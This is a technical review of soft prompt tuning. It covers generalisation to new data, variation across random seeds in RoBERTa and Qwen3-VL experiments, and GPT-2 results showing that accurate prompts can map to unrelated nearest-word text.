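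The success of prompt tuning also depended on how T5 was originally trained. T5 learned by filling in gaps in text, with special markers showing where each gap was, so it had never produced ordinary sentences. Lester and colleagues therefore usually trained it for another 100,000 steps on continuing normal text before freezing it. Without this step, prompt tuning worked well for only two of the five model sizes. On many tasks, the middle-sized models scored zero because they never learned to produce a permitted answer, and instead copied part of the input or returned nothing.

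The three runs at each size gave similar scores, so run-to-run instability does not explain those failures. Three runs are few, however, and later experiments with twenty seeds better show how much results vary.

Lester and colleagues call the largest model the most robust because these design choices affect its performance the least. All the SuperGLUE tests used inputs similar to the training data.

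### A vote among five prompts

One frozen model can work with many prompts, so an operator can train several for the same task and combine their predictions by voting. Five prompts need only one copy of the model, which can process an input with all five in a single batch. Storing five separately fine-tuned copies of the largest T5 would take about 210 gigabytes.

Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for each SuperGLUE task and took the majority answer. The individual prompts averaged 90.5, the best prompt for each task averaged 91.0, and the majority vote scored 91.3. The vote did at least as well as the best single prompt on every task. This matters because nobody knows in advance which prompt will be best.

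The gain is small because the prompts tend to make the same mistakes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they averaged 91.1% accuracy. If each prompt had that accuracy $a$ and made its errors independently, the majority of five would be right with probability

$$a^5 + 5a^4(1-a) + 10a^3(1-a)^2 \approx 0.994$$

The actual vote was right 91.7% of the time. Voting removes errors caused by chance in a particular run, but not errors that all the runs share. It might help more on inputs like TextbookQA, where runs differ more, but Lester and colleagues did not try it there.

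### Hospital notes and document search

In April 2026, Ostermann and colleagues still rated soft prompts positively for generalisation, citing only the 2021 paper. In tests since that paper, soft prompts have again generalised better than full fine-tuning, most clearly with methods that train vectors at every layer. This advantage does not extend reliably to small models, and the evidence that soft prompts generalise better than LoRA is weak.

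The closest test of freezing a model's weights uses clinical notes. In *Model Tuning or Prompt Tuning?*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models to find mentions of social circumstances that affect health. The training notes came from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, and the new test notes came from the University of Washington. They added trained vectors at every layer of models from GatorTron, a family trained on clinical text. In one version they trained only those vectors, and in the other they also trained all the model's weights.

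| Model and training | F1, familiar source | F1, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 billion weights, all trained | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| 3.9 billion weights, frozen | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| 8.9 billion weights, all trained | 86.1 | 81.5 |
| 8.9 billion weights, frozen | 85.9 | 83.0 |

Freezing the model's weights lowered scores by about 0.2 points on familiar notes but raised them by 1.5 to 1.7 points on notes from the new hospital. The gain was 1.2 to 1.3 points on the harder task of also linking each circumstance to its details. Both versions had the same vectors, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference. The vectors were also fairly large, with 2.5% to 6% as many numbers as the model. The result therefore favours the explanation that frozen weights preserve useful knowledge over the explanation that a prompt is too small to memorise anything. The gains are small, though, and Peng and colleagues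 do not report how much they varied between runs.

With a small model of 345 million weights, however, freezing lowered the score on this task by nearly four points even on familiar notes. *Improving Generalizability of Extracting Social Determinants of Health Using Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar limit across hospitals. It tested P-tuning, a close relative of prompt tuning, on GatorTron models of several sizes. All but the smallest found relevant mentions better than two conventionally fine-tuned models. The larger models may have done better partly because of their size, since the fine-tuned models were also small and one was the same 345-million-weight GatorTron. But when the shift was from cancer patients to patients using opioids, even the smallest P-tuned model was better than the fine-tuned models at identifying circumstances and their details together.

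*Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning Makes Generalized and Calibrated Neural Text Retrievers* (Tam, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with P-Tuning v2, a form of prefix tuning, for document search. One of the search models, DPR, was trained on general-knowledge questions answered by Wikipedia. On questions like those in its training, both versions found a passage containing the answer among their top 20 results 80.6% of the time. Tam and colleagues then tested both versions on BEIR, a benchmark that includes scientific claims, financial questions and arguments. A BEIR score of 1 means that the ten highest-ranked documents are in the ideal order.

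The average over 14 sets was 0.307 with the prefix and 0.255 with full fine-tuning. Unlike the T5 result, this gain does not depend on one dataset. The prefix did better on 13 of the 14 sets, and its average advantage is still 0.036 when the set with the largest gain, Quora questions, is excluded. For ColBERT, a search model trained on web queries, the prefix raised the average from 0.444 to 0.468, but about half of that gain came from one collection of arguments.

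Two details limit these results. The scores for full fine-tuning came from BEIR's published report, while Tam and colleagues tried several training settings for their own method because it was sensitive to the learning rate. Also, although DPR was more robust with a prefix than without one, it still did much worse than BM25, an older method that mainly counts matching words and needs no neural training. BM25 averaged 0.430.

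The same experiments suggest that limiting the number of trained values was enough to produce the kind of benefit seen with the prefix. DPR's training had excluded SQuAD, so SQuAD's questions were unfamiliar. Full fine-tuning found an answer in the top 20 results for 51.6% of them, prefix tuning for 54.6% and prompt tuning for 56.1%. A method that trains only the bias terms, the constants added inside each layer, reached 56.0%, although it changes a very small number of the model's own weights.

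Tam and colleagues also found that the prefix helped most on unusually short or long queries. They suggest that full fine-tuning ties a model to the lengths in its training data by changing the vectors that mark word positions. According to the attention formula, long inputs dilute a prefix, but this dilution did not outweigh the benefit at the lengths they tested.

### Where plain prompt tuning fails

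Waldis and Gurevych (2023), in *Bridging Topic, Domain, and Language Shifts*, report a much worse result for prompt tuning. They tested models on topics or kinds of text that were entirely absent from training. For example, a model might judge arguments about solar energy after learning from other debates. They used DeBERTa-v3, a small model by current standards, on seven English tasks. Average F1 was 71.2 with all weights trained, 71.0 with LoRA and 47.2 with prompt tuning.

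The prompts probably scored low because they had not learned the tasks in the first place, rather than because the topics changed. In classifying product reviews as positive or negative, prompt tuning scored 53.4 and LoRA 94.9. Waldis and Gurevych also tested the frozen model with a written template and no training, and it averaged 50.5 on the same seven tasks, higher than with a trained prompt. They do not report how the trained prompts did on familiar topics, so the experiment cannot separate poor learning from poor transfer. The low scores fit the finding on T5 that prompt tuning needs a large model. LoRA's score also shows that training few parameters does not by itself bring an advantage over training them all.

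A newer comparison with LoRA favours soft prompts, though for a reason that has little to do with freezing. Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026), in *SPADE*, trained two prompts on a frozen Qwen3-8B model to detect AI-written text. One prompt, $c_{\text{ai}}$, should make AI-written text more probable to the model, and the other, $c_{\text{h}}$, should do the same for human writing. For a text $x$, let $C(x,c)$ be the negative logarithm of its probability after prompt $c$. The detector's score is

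$$C(x,c_{\text{h}}) - C(x,c_{\text{ai}})$$

and a high score indicates AI writing. The ordinary loss would just lower $C$ for each prompt's own class, which might make both classes more probable together. SPADE adds a penalty unless a prompt favours its own class over the other by a set margin.

The test texts came from two collections unlike the training data. The figures below are the probability, in per cent, that a detector gives a random AI-written text a higher score than a random human-written one.

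| Detector | EvoBench | RAID |
|---|---|---|
| SPADE, two soft prompts | 97.7 | 95.7 |
| The same prompts with the ordinary loss | 95.7 | 79.7 |
| ImBD, a detector trained with LoRA | 92.9 | 87.5 |
| RoBERTa, fully fine-tuned | 88.7 | 84.6 |

With the ordinary loss, the soft prompts score below both competing methods on RAID, so the training objective accounts for much of the difference. Because ImBD uses its own objective, the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving the model's layers unchanged. The base model also mattered, as SPADE's RAID score fell to 89.7 on the older Falcon-7B, about the same as a detector that needs no training.

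A shift in language can affect the decision rule more than the prompts, as one of SPADE's failures shows. When trained on English and tested on German, it had an F1 of only 64, although training on German and testing on English gave more than 99. With the cut-off fixed at zero instead of fitted to the training language, F1 was above 93 in every language. The two prompts still separated human from AI writing in German, but the cut-off fitted to English was wrong for German.

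A single prompt also struggles when it has to serve many tasks. In *PromptEmbedder*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted language models to represent texts as vectors for search, classification and similar uses, and tested them on 41 datasets. A fixed soft prompt performed worse than LoRA, but when a second, small language model generated five soft vectors to suit each task's instructions, the system reached 96.0% to 99.8% of LoRA's performance. The tests do not separate new kinds of text from familiar ones, but the fixed prompt's weakness fits the coin experiments, where one prompt could not handle a mixture of tasks.

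Most of these tests train on one research dataset and test on another. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) instead studies requests real users sent to chatbots. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned models on requests from one period, group of users or place and tested them on requests from another. On average, these models lost 73% of direct comparisons with models trained on requests from the target setting. They did not test soft prompts, so it remains unknown whether freezing the weights would reduce that loss.

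## RoBERTa and Qwen3-VL: the same training repeated with new random seeds

The T5 experiments used three training runs per setting, which is too few to show how often training goes badly. In *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) carried out the first systematic audit with more runs. They trained RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights, on 12 English comprehension tasks. They used 20 random seeds for each of the eight smaller tasks and 10 for each of the four with more than 10,000 training examples. They compared full fine-tuning with prefix tuning, LoRA, adapters (small trained networks inserted into every layer) and a method that trains only the bias terms.

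The audit omits plain prompt tuning because that method does poorly on models this small, as the T5 results also suggest. The audit therefore concerns vectors trained for every layer, although Chen and colleagues often call this "prompt-tuning" too.

### Choosing a checkpoint on the test data

A training program saves versions of the model or prompt, called checkpoints, at intervals. Researchers normally pick the checkpoint that scores best on a validation set and report its score on a separate test set. The GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks keep their test answers private and limit submissions, so many researchers used the public development set both to pick the checkpoint and to report its score. Chen and colleagues list Lester and colleagues' T5 paper as one example.

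This inflates the result because scores fluctuate during training, so the highest one is partly luck. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, by splitting its development set in half. They always reported accuracy on the second half, but chose the checkpoint on either the first half or the second. Over 20 runs, choosing on the second half raised prefix tuning's average accuracy from 57.8% to 67.2%, the largest gain among the five methods. LoRA gained 2.6 points and full fine-tuning only 0.3.

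This criticism applies to Lester and colleagues' SuperGLUE scores, but largely not to their results on unfamiliar question sets, because for those they chose checkpoints on SQuAD and tested on other data.

### Prefix tuning under a fair test

For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues set aside a tenth of each training set to choose checkpoints and used the whole development set as the test set. The table gives means and standard deviations for five of the 12 tasks. The CB scores are F1 and the others are accuracy.

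| Task | Training examples | Full fine-tuning | Prefix tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | Under 1,000 | 70.0 ± 13.3 | 46.6 ± 5.7 | 82.1 ± 9.6 |
| COPA | Under 1,000 | 54.7 ± 3.4 | 55.4 ± 5.1 | 66.4 ± 9.1 |
| RTE | 1,000 to 10,000 | 73.8 ± 3.2 | 57.4 ± 8.0 | 69.7 ± 7.9 |
| BoolQ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 78.8 ± 0.7 | 75.4 ± 0.5 | 76.9 ± 1.3 |
| MNLI | Over 10,000 | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 86.3 ± 0.1 | 87.0 ± 0.2 |

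Over all 12 tasks, prefix tuning averaged 74.7, full fine-tuning 79.4 and LoRA 80.3. RTE has two possible answers, so an average of 57% is not far above guessing. Yet on most tasks the best prefix-tuning run came close to the best fine-tuned run, so a researcher who reported one good run could have concluded that the two methods performed equally well. Chen and colleagues suspect that this happened in earlier work, though their suspicion applies less to Lester and colleagues, who trained three prompts per setting.

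Methods other than prefix tuning were also unstable. On CB, full fine-tuning had the largest standard deviation of the three methods in the table. On the four most variable tasks, the best and worst runs of a method could differ by more than 30 points.

Scores can also vary little between seeds because almost none of the runs learned the task. This happened with prefix tuning when Chen and colleagues cut the MNLI training set to 500 examples. Prefix tuning scored 36.4 ± 1.5, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing among MNLI's three possible answers, while full fine-tuning scored 58.6 ± 6.2.

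### What the seed changes

The seed affects both the starting values and the order of the training examples, and Chen and colleagues separated the two on COPA, where the model chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects. The standard deviation for prefix tuning was 5.1 points when only the starting values changed, 5.0 when only the order changed, and 5.1 when both did. If the two sources made independent contributions, their variances would add up, and the combined figure would be about

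$$\sqrt{5.1^2 + 5.0^2} \approx 7.1$$

The measured figure is no larger than the figure for either source alone. Any small disturbance seems to be enough to change a run's outcome. If so, fixing only the starting values would not make training repeatable.

The spread across seeds depended more on the number of training steps than on the number of examples. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 and on 2,000 examples from WiC, a task about word meanings, and the spread was about the same after the same number of steps. It rose at first, while the runs were still learning, and then fell. It took longer to start falling with prefix tuning than with the other methods. Training on small datasets therefore looks unstable partly because a fixed number of passes through them gives few steps.

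Longer training does not reliably solve this problem, however. In *MEAL*, Köksal, Schick and Schütze (2022) fully fine-tuned a small language model with written prompts on a few dozen examples per task. Longer training at a lower learning rate reduced the average standard deviation from 1.07 to 0.27 points, but it also reduced average accuracy from 71.5% to 69.3%, with a drop of 7.3 points on one task. A failed run also cannot always be detected from its training loss. Two runs on RTE both had almost zero training loss, but one scored 71.5% on new examples and the other 58.5%.

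### Qwen3-VL: where the vectors go and how they start

The September 2026 study *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tested soft prompts under harder conditions. The model had to find and label objects in 20 collections of images. Each collection had a ten-shot training set and one to three trained vectors, which averaged 7,168 trained numbers. Detection scores depend on both finding the right objects and drawing accurate boxes around them.

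An input to Qwen3-VL contains image vectors followed by text, so a soft prompt can go before, between or after them. The model reads from left to right, so the image can affect only prompt vectors placed after it, and those vectors can affect only text placed after them. The researchers tried all six orders of image, text and prompt on nine of the collections. The order image, prompt, text averaged 12.4, compared with 9.6 with the prompt at the front and 8.9 with no prompt. On aerial photographs and documents, however, the order text, prompt, image worked better.

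They started the vectors from the embedding of a single space character, which should leave the meaning of the request nearly unchanged, so that training begins close to the untuned model's behaviour. This start gave an average detection score of 12.4, compared with 9.9 for random values, 9.6 for words describing the task and 9.0 for the names of the objects. The ranking was different for small T5 models, where the embeddings of the answer words worked best. Starting from the average of all the model's word embeddings gave the lowest validation loss on every collection but an average detection score of only 7.5, so loss was again a poor guide to detection performance.

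All of these comparisons used one run per setting. The researchers later repeated the preferred setting with two more seeds, and the results make the position's advantage much less certain. The averages below, calculated from their scores, cover seven of the nine collections. They exclude the dental images, where every prompt scored about zero, and wb-prova. For wb-prova, the researchers report 28.8 for the default seed in one place and 12 to 13 in another, and mention a difference in the image-size setting.

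| Position of the prompt | Seed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Between image and text | 42 (default) | 11.9 |
| Between image and text | 123 | 9.2 |
| Between image and text | 2024 | 8.9 |
| Before image and text | 42 (default) | 9.0 |
| No prompt | – | 7.5 |

With either of the other seeds, the preferred position did about as well as the front position did with the default seed. The front position's score might also change with new seeds, so the placement effect is unproven but not refuted. The same caution applies to the space-character start. The default-seed prompt beat the untuned model on all seven of these collections, but 4 of the 14 prompts trained with the other seeds scored below the untuned model.

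A test with a robot gives better evidence that where the vectors are placed can matter. The researchers adapted $\pi_{0.5}$, a model in which one part processes images and instructions and another produces the movements. On a task of moving an object from a counter to a cabinet, the untuned model succeeded in 5.0% of trials (3 of 60). With vectors only in the part that reads instructions, the success rate was 1.7%, and changing the number of vectors or the learning rate did not reliably help. Also putting vectors in the part that produces movements raised success to 23.3% (14 of 60), although single seeds ranged from 10% to 30%. The same kind of prompt lowered success at opening a drawer from 30.0% to 21.7%. It appears to have replaced the model's existing ability with a worse one learned from ten demonstrations.

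### The spread between three seeds

On one collection of camera images, flir-camera-objects, the three training runs scored 16.55, 16.96 and 7.00. Their mean is 13.50, and their standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{(16.55-13.50)^2 + (16.96-13.50)^2 + (7.00-13.50)^2}{2}} \approx 5.64$$

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is $5.64/13.50$, or about 42%. The untuned model scored 9.3, so two of the runs did considerably better than it and one did worse.

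Across the eight collections with scores above zero, the coefficient ranged from 12% to 43% and averaged 28%. Small test sets do not explain the variation, because the airport photographs had the smallest coefficient even though they had the fewest test images, 34. The largest test set contained 500 camera images.

The model generates its answers partly at random, so some of the spread could have come from testing. To check this, the Qwen3-VL study repeated only the test for one trained prompt per collection, with three seeds for generating the answers. The standard deviation averaged 0.17 points and never exceeded 0.51, so almost all of the spread arose during training.

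They attribute it to training reaching different solutions from different starting values. But every run in this check started from the same space character, so the starting values cannot have differed. The order of the examples is a more likely cause, which fits the COPA result.

They also repeated the training with LoRA at rank 64, the setting that had matched the soft prompt's accuracy. LoRA had the smaller standard deviation on six of the eight collections. The soft prompt's standard deviation was 7.9 times LoRA's on average, but the camera images, with a ratio of 36.9, account for much of that figure, and the median ratio is about 3.6. LoRA's consistency on the camera images was of little use, since its scores there averaged 5.0, well below the untuned model's. On the seven collections in the table above, the soft prompt averaged 10.0 over the seeds and LoRA averaged 10.1, so the main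 difference for a user who trains only once is the soft prompt's higher risk of a bad result.

Three runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the true value is about half to six times the measured value. For a single collection, even a sixfold difference between two methods could be chance. The results for all eight collections together are more convincing than any one ratio.

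### Does training fewer numbers make a method steadier?

The two studies give opposite accounts of how the number of trained values affects stability. Chen and colleagues conclude that training fewer values makes a method more stable. The Qwen3-VL researchers, by contrast, attribute the spread largely to the soft prompt's "tiny parameter count".

Chen and colleagues changed the size of each method while keeping the method itself the same. These are the standard deviations on COPA over 20 runs:

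| Method | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Prefix tuning, 32, 64 or 128 vectors | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| LoRA, rank 8, 16 or 32 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 9.2 |

With 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.76 to 1.46 times the measured value. The differences for prefix tuning and LoRA are therefore too small to count as evidence, and only the adapters show a trend that may be real. The prefixes averaged between 52% and 55% on a two-choice task, close to chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about prefixes that work. Chen and colleagues report the same tendency on CB.

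The Qwen3-VL experiment compared two methods, LoRA and a soft prompt. LoRA trained about 24,000 times as many parameters, and it trained them inside every layer instead of at the input. The soft prompt's learning rate was 100 times as high, and the training schedules also differed. Any of these differences could have produced the extra spread in the soft prompt's results. The RoBERTa and Qwen3-VL conclusions could both be true, since a longer prompt could be less stable than a short one while both are less stable than LoRA.

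Other experiments on prompt length mostly agree with Chen and colleagues. *Parameter Efficient Tuning Allows Scalable Personalization of LLMs for Text Entry* (2023) tried soft prompts of 10, 25 and 100 vectors and found the longer ones harder to train stably. *An Empirical Study on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for MultiModal Large Language Models* (2024) tested prefix length on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. On science questions, a prefix of 10 vectors scored 73.4 ± 2.6 over three seeds, and one of 40 vectors scored 56.2 ± 19.2. But prefixes of 20 and 30 vectors had smaller spreads than the one of 10, so the spread did not grow steadily with length. For LoRA and adapters, the effect of size reversed between two datasets. Raising LoRA's rank from 16 to 128 reduced the standard deviation from 0.53 to 0.12 on one dataset and increased it from 0.32 to 0.85 on the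 other.

*Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the Qwen3-VL explanation. The paper trained Qwen3.5-0.8B by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, on five reasoning tasks with 700 examples each. The soft prompt had 66,000 trained parameters and LoRA had 3.19 million. Over three seeds, the standard deviation ranged from 0.6 to 2.7 points for the soft prompt and from 0.8 to 1.6 for LoRA, and the soft prompt varied less than LoRA on two of the tasks. The paper also trained the pixels of an image as a prompt. This image had three times as many trained parameters as the soft prompt, yet its results on a tool-calling task ranged from 68% to 83%, while the soft prompts stayed within 1.3 points of each other. *MetaTT* (2025) also found that LoRA and two related methods with fewer trained parameters had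 similar spreads on RoBERTa.

The number of trained values alone evidently predicts stability poorly. An experiment to settle its role would have to vary that number separately from the method. Soft prompts and LoRA can be matched exactly in size on Qwen3-VL-8B. Its embeddings have 4,096 entries, so two soft-prompt vectors contain 8,192 numbers, as does a rank-1 LoRA on a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. Researchers could start from that pair and enlarge both in equal steps, using the same images and 20 seeds and tuning the learning rate separately for each setting. The smallest LoRA should vary about as much as the prompt if the small number of trained values causes the instability, whereas the prompt should remain less stable at every size if the cause is training at the input. Twenty runs of each would reliably detect a difference only if one standard deviation were roughly twice the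 other. The gap in the Qwen3-VL study was large enough to detect this way.

### Larger models and more data

Janusko and colleagues' judge experiments, published in November 2026, suggest that soft prompts do not inherently produce large spreads. They repeated the training with three seeds. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the standard deviation of agreement with human raters was at most 0.015, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For Llama 3.2 1B, it reached 0.09 on personalisation, and the model's results on bias were highly unstable with random starting values.

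Janusko and colleagues conclude that stability generally increases with model size, which agrees with the T5 finding that design choices matter less in larger models. But these two models also come from different families, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. When the researchers removed the judge's written rubric and relied on the trained vectors alone, Qwen 3.5 9B remained stable, but results for Llama 3.1 8B became more variable and its agreement on toxicity fell from 0.75 to 0.58.

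Qwen3-VL-8B's detection prompts varied widely between seeds, although the model is nearly as large as the judge, whose results were steady. The judge had thousands of training examples and had to produce only one digit, while Qwen3-VL-8B had a ten-shot set for each image collection. The amount of data and the number of training steps are plausible reasons for the difference, and the audit's results on WiC are consistent with this, but no experiment has varied either one for these models.

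### How to measure the variation

A sound test needs separate data for training, choosing a checkpoint and reporting the result, with a validation set large enough to be informative. In the Qwen3-VL study, the researchers repeated their method on another model, Gemma-4-12B, and chose settings on a held-out part of each ten-shot training set. The chosen prompts appeared to gain 11.0 points on that held-out part but gained only 0.8 on the test images. On three of the eight collections, prompts that appeared to improve results on the held-out part made them worse on the test images.

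The number of seeds needed depends on the claim. Three can reveal that a method is very unstable, but comparing the stability of two methods takes closer to 20. Researchers should publish every run's score, including failures. Finding no significant difference between two methods is not enough to show that they are equally good, because noisy results make that finding likely even when the methods differ. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) instead sets in advance the largest difference that will count as equality.

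Training noise needs separating from two kinds of evaluation noise. Repeating the test on one trained prompt measures the randomness in generating answers. The limited number of test questions is another source of error, which affects every run on the same test alike. RTE's development set has 277 examples, so an accuracy of 57.4% has a sampling error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.574 \times 0.426}{277}} \approx 0.030$$

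or 3.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between prefix-tuning runs on the same examples was 8.0 points. A paper that quoted only the sampling error would therefore greatly understate how much a new training run might differ. The LoRA experiments in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gave a similar result, with training variation about twice the error that papers usually quote.

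Chudoba and colleagues combine the two errors with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. They randomly draw training runs, then test questions, allowing repeats in both, and compute the difference between two methods on that sample. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as a range that reflects both the training runs and the choice of questions.

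These measurements should be repeated on changed inputs, because runs that agree on familiar data may disagree elsewhere, as the T5 prompts did on textbook questions. *Concentrate Attention* (2024) reports how much results varied on datasets absent from training when prompts had five kinds of starting values. Accuracy in judging film reviews ranged from 62% to 67%, with a standard deviation of 2.25 points. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the standard deviation was only 0.87 points, but accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Such measurements are rare. Janusko and colleagues trained their judges with three seeds but tested only the reference prompts, from a single seed, on ToxiGen, so it is not known whether the 9B model's results would be as steady on unfamiliar text.

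## GPT-2: equally accurate prompts that read as unrelated text

Retraining with a new seed can change a prompt's score, but two prompts with the same score can also be very different. In a 2021 experiment on GPT-2, researchers found accurate prompts for the same task that were close, in embedding space, to dozens of texts that had nothing to do with it, including a line of computer code. Translating those prompts into their nearest words would have given a false idea of what they did.

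### Training a prompt to stay near an unrelated text

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding is closest to it. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu et al., 2021) tested whether the resulting text has to relate to the task. The study used GPT-2 Large (774 million weights), five tasks of classifying short texts, and 62 target texts unrelated to these tasks: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection.

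For each task and target text, they trained a prompt with one vector per token of the text, starting from the embeddings of those tokens. Ordinary prompt tuning lets the vectors drift wherever the task loss takes them, so Khashabi and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the text. If $P_i$ is the $i$-th of $p$ prompt vectors and $w_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token in the target text, the new loss is

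$$\text{loss}(P) + \frac{\gamma}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\lVert P_i - w_i\rVert^2$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. At zero, the method is ordinary prompt tuning, and at very high values the vectors hardly move and accuracy is poor. A value of 0.01 gave a reasonable balance on every task.

After 2,000 training steps, they mapped each vector to its nearest word, the one whose embedding had the largest dot product with it. They then used F1 to measure how much these words overlapped with the target text. For comparison, they trained prompts without the penalty, using the same length and starting values. The figures below are averages over the 62 texts and three seeds.

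| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Relative loss | Overlap with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: film reviews, good or bad | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5: film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews: topics of news stories | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj: opinion or fact | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC: type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

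On every task except TREC, the prompt read almost exactly like the unrelated text and lost at most 2% of its accuracy. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, but read word for word as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews with 50.5% accuracy, about the average for that task, but read as a C++ function for keeping a number within a range.

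Texts that correctly described the task were no better as targets than unrelated texts. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five such descriptions for each task, and prompts held near them lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, compared with 1.4% for the unrelated texts. Among the unrelated texts, the average loss was about 2.2% for instructions for other tasks and 0.6% for random sentences, so a prompt may perform its task slightly less well when held near an instruction for a different one.

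Every prompt started at its target text, so the penalty only had to keep it nearby. The experiment therefore shows that good prompts exist close to almost any text, but not that ordinary training would end up close to a misleading text.

With larger models, it was easier to find accurate prompts that read as unrelated text. On SST-2, the relative loss of accuracy was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and 0.2% for the largest, with 1.5 billion. Longer prompts also helped. On AGNews, prompts of four vectors could not do the task while staying close to their target, and overlapped with it by less than 60%. With 14 vectors or more, the overlap was nearly complete and the loss of accuracy was small.

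### Many vectors for each word

A word has one embedding, but infinitely many vectors are closer to that embedding than to any other word's. If the nearest other embedding is at distance $r$, these include every vector less than $r/2$ away. A prompt's vectors can change within these regions without changing how the prompt reads. Geometry alone does not guarantee that the regions contain good prompts for many tasks. Khashabi and colleagues attribute the presence of such prompts to the network's depth, which lets later layers turn small differences in the input into large differences in the output.

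Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, tested such regions directly on three models that connect text with images. One model generated pictures, one found objects in them and one classified them. The researchers trained single vectors to act as new words, each standing for a concept shown in eight pictures. For each model, they used 40 concepts, ten starting words per concept and four limits on how far a vector could move from its starting word, which made 4,800 vectors in total.

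Performance stopped improving once a vector could move half the distance from its starting word to the nearest other word, which left the starting word still the closest. Vectors that started from unrelated words also did as well as those that started from the concept's own name. One vector beside "strawberry" made the image generator Stable Diffusion draw a sombrero. The same vector produced strawberries when only the early layers of the text encoder were used, so its meaning changed in the later layers. Each of these vectors stands for one word in a written phrase, so the results extend the GPT-2 finding to other models but not to prompts that specify a whole task.

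### What equal accuracy leaves open

The GPT-2 experiment shows that, for each task, training can end at any of a large number of prompts with about the same accuracy on the usual test. That accuracy may therefore not show how a prompt will behave on other inputs. For example, one prompt for film reviews might make GPT-2 respond to words of praise and blame, while another also makes it respond to the names of popular actors. The two prompts could score the same on film reviews but differently on restaurant reviews.

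The experiment by Khashabi and colleagues gives a reason to expect prompts to diverge on new inputs, but it did not test whether they do. The test data came from the same sources as the training data, and different vectors could still produce the same answers on every input. Two prompts that are each 92% accurate on SST-2 could disagree on none of the reviews or on as many as 16%, and the average accuracies do not show how often they disagree.

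Other kinds of training do produce this divergence. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. In examples from medical imaging, language processing and other fields, such models behaved very differently in use. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) draws on an experiment by McCoy and colleagues, who fully fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 models scored about the same on familiar data but varied widely on sentence pairs designed to detect whether a model relies on shared words. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "the judge was thanked by the lawyer".

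For soft prompts, the closest thing to a direct measurement is the T5 result on textbook questions, where runs that had performed similarly on SQuAD performed differently. However, those prompts differed only by chance, and no one had constrained them to stay close to different texts.

### Replacing trained vectors with their nearest words

If the nearest words capture what a prompt has learned, they should work in its place. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tested this on eight of its image collections by replacing each trained vector with the embedding of the nearest word. On six, the words kept about a third of the prompt's gain over the untuned model. On the other two, the model did worse with the words than with no prompt. Over all eight, the words kept about a quarter of the gain.

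Even that quarter may overstate how much the words capture. The baseline model had nothing inserted, so part of the gain could come from having any extra token between the image and the text. The scores also come from single training runs, and this study's results varied a lot between seeds.

The words nearest to a prompt's vectors may mostly reflect where training began. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined prompts of 256 vectors for six language models. In every model, 84% to 100% of the vectors were still closest to the word they started from. Yet in five of the models the vectors had moved far from that word, with a median cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.34, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Someone reading the nearest words would therefore see mostly the random words that training started from.

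### Moving a prompt to another model

Moving the Qwen3-VL prompts to Qwen3.5-9B raised scores by 0.8 points on average, but the change varied widely between collections. According to the Qwen3-VL study, scores rose on 13 of the 20 collections, by an average of 2.9 points, and fell on the other seven, by an average of 3.1. Scores on sports pictures rose by 5.3 points.

The score for industrial pictures fell 2.9 points to 1.3, but this loss is uncertain because the study's results for each collection don't match it. In those results, the three industrial collections average 4.6 after the same transfer, slightly above the newer model's 4.3 without a prompt. The overall averages also differ between the two sets of results, at 10.7 and 11.6.

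Converting the soft prompts into written instructions, which any language model can read, did not help Qwen3.5-9B on average. The researchers had Qwen3-VL describe the objects in the training pictures with the soft prompt in place, then condensed the descriptions into an instruction. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 9.3 with these instructions and 9.9 with no added prompt. The original vectors did better than the instructions on 18 of the 20 collections.

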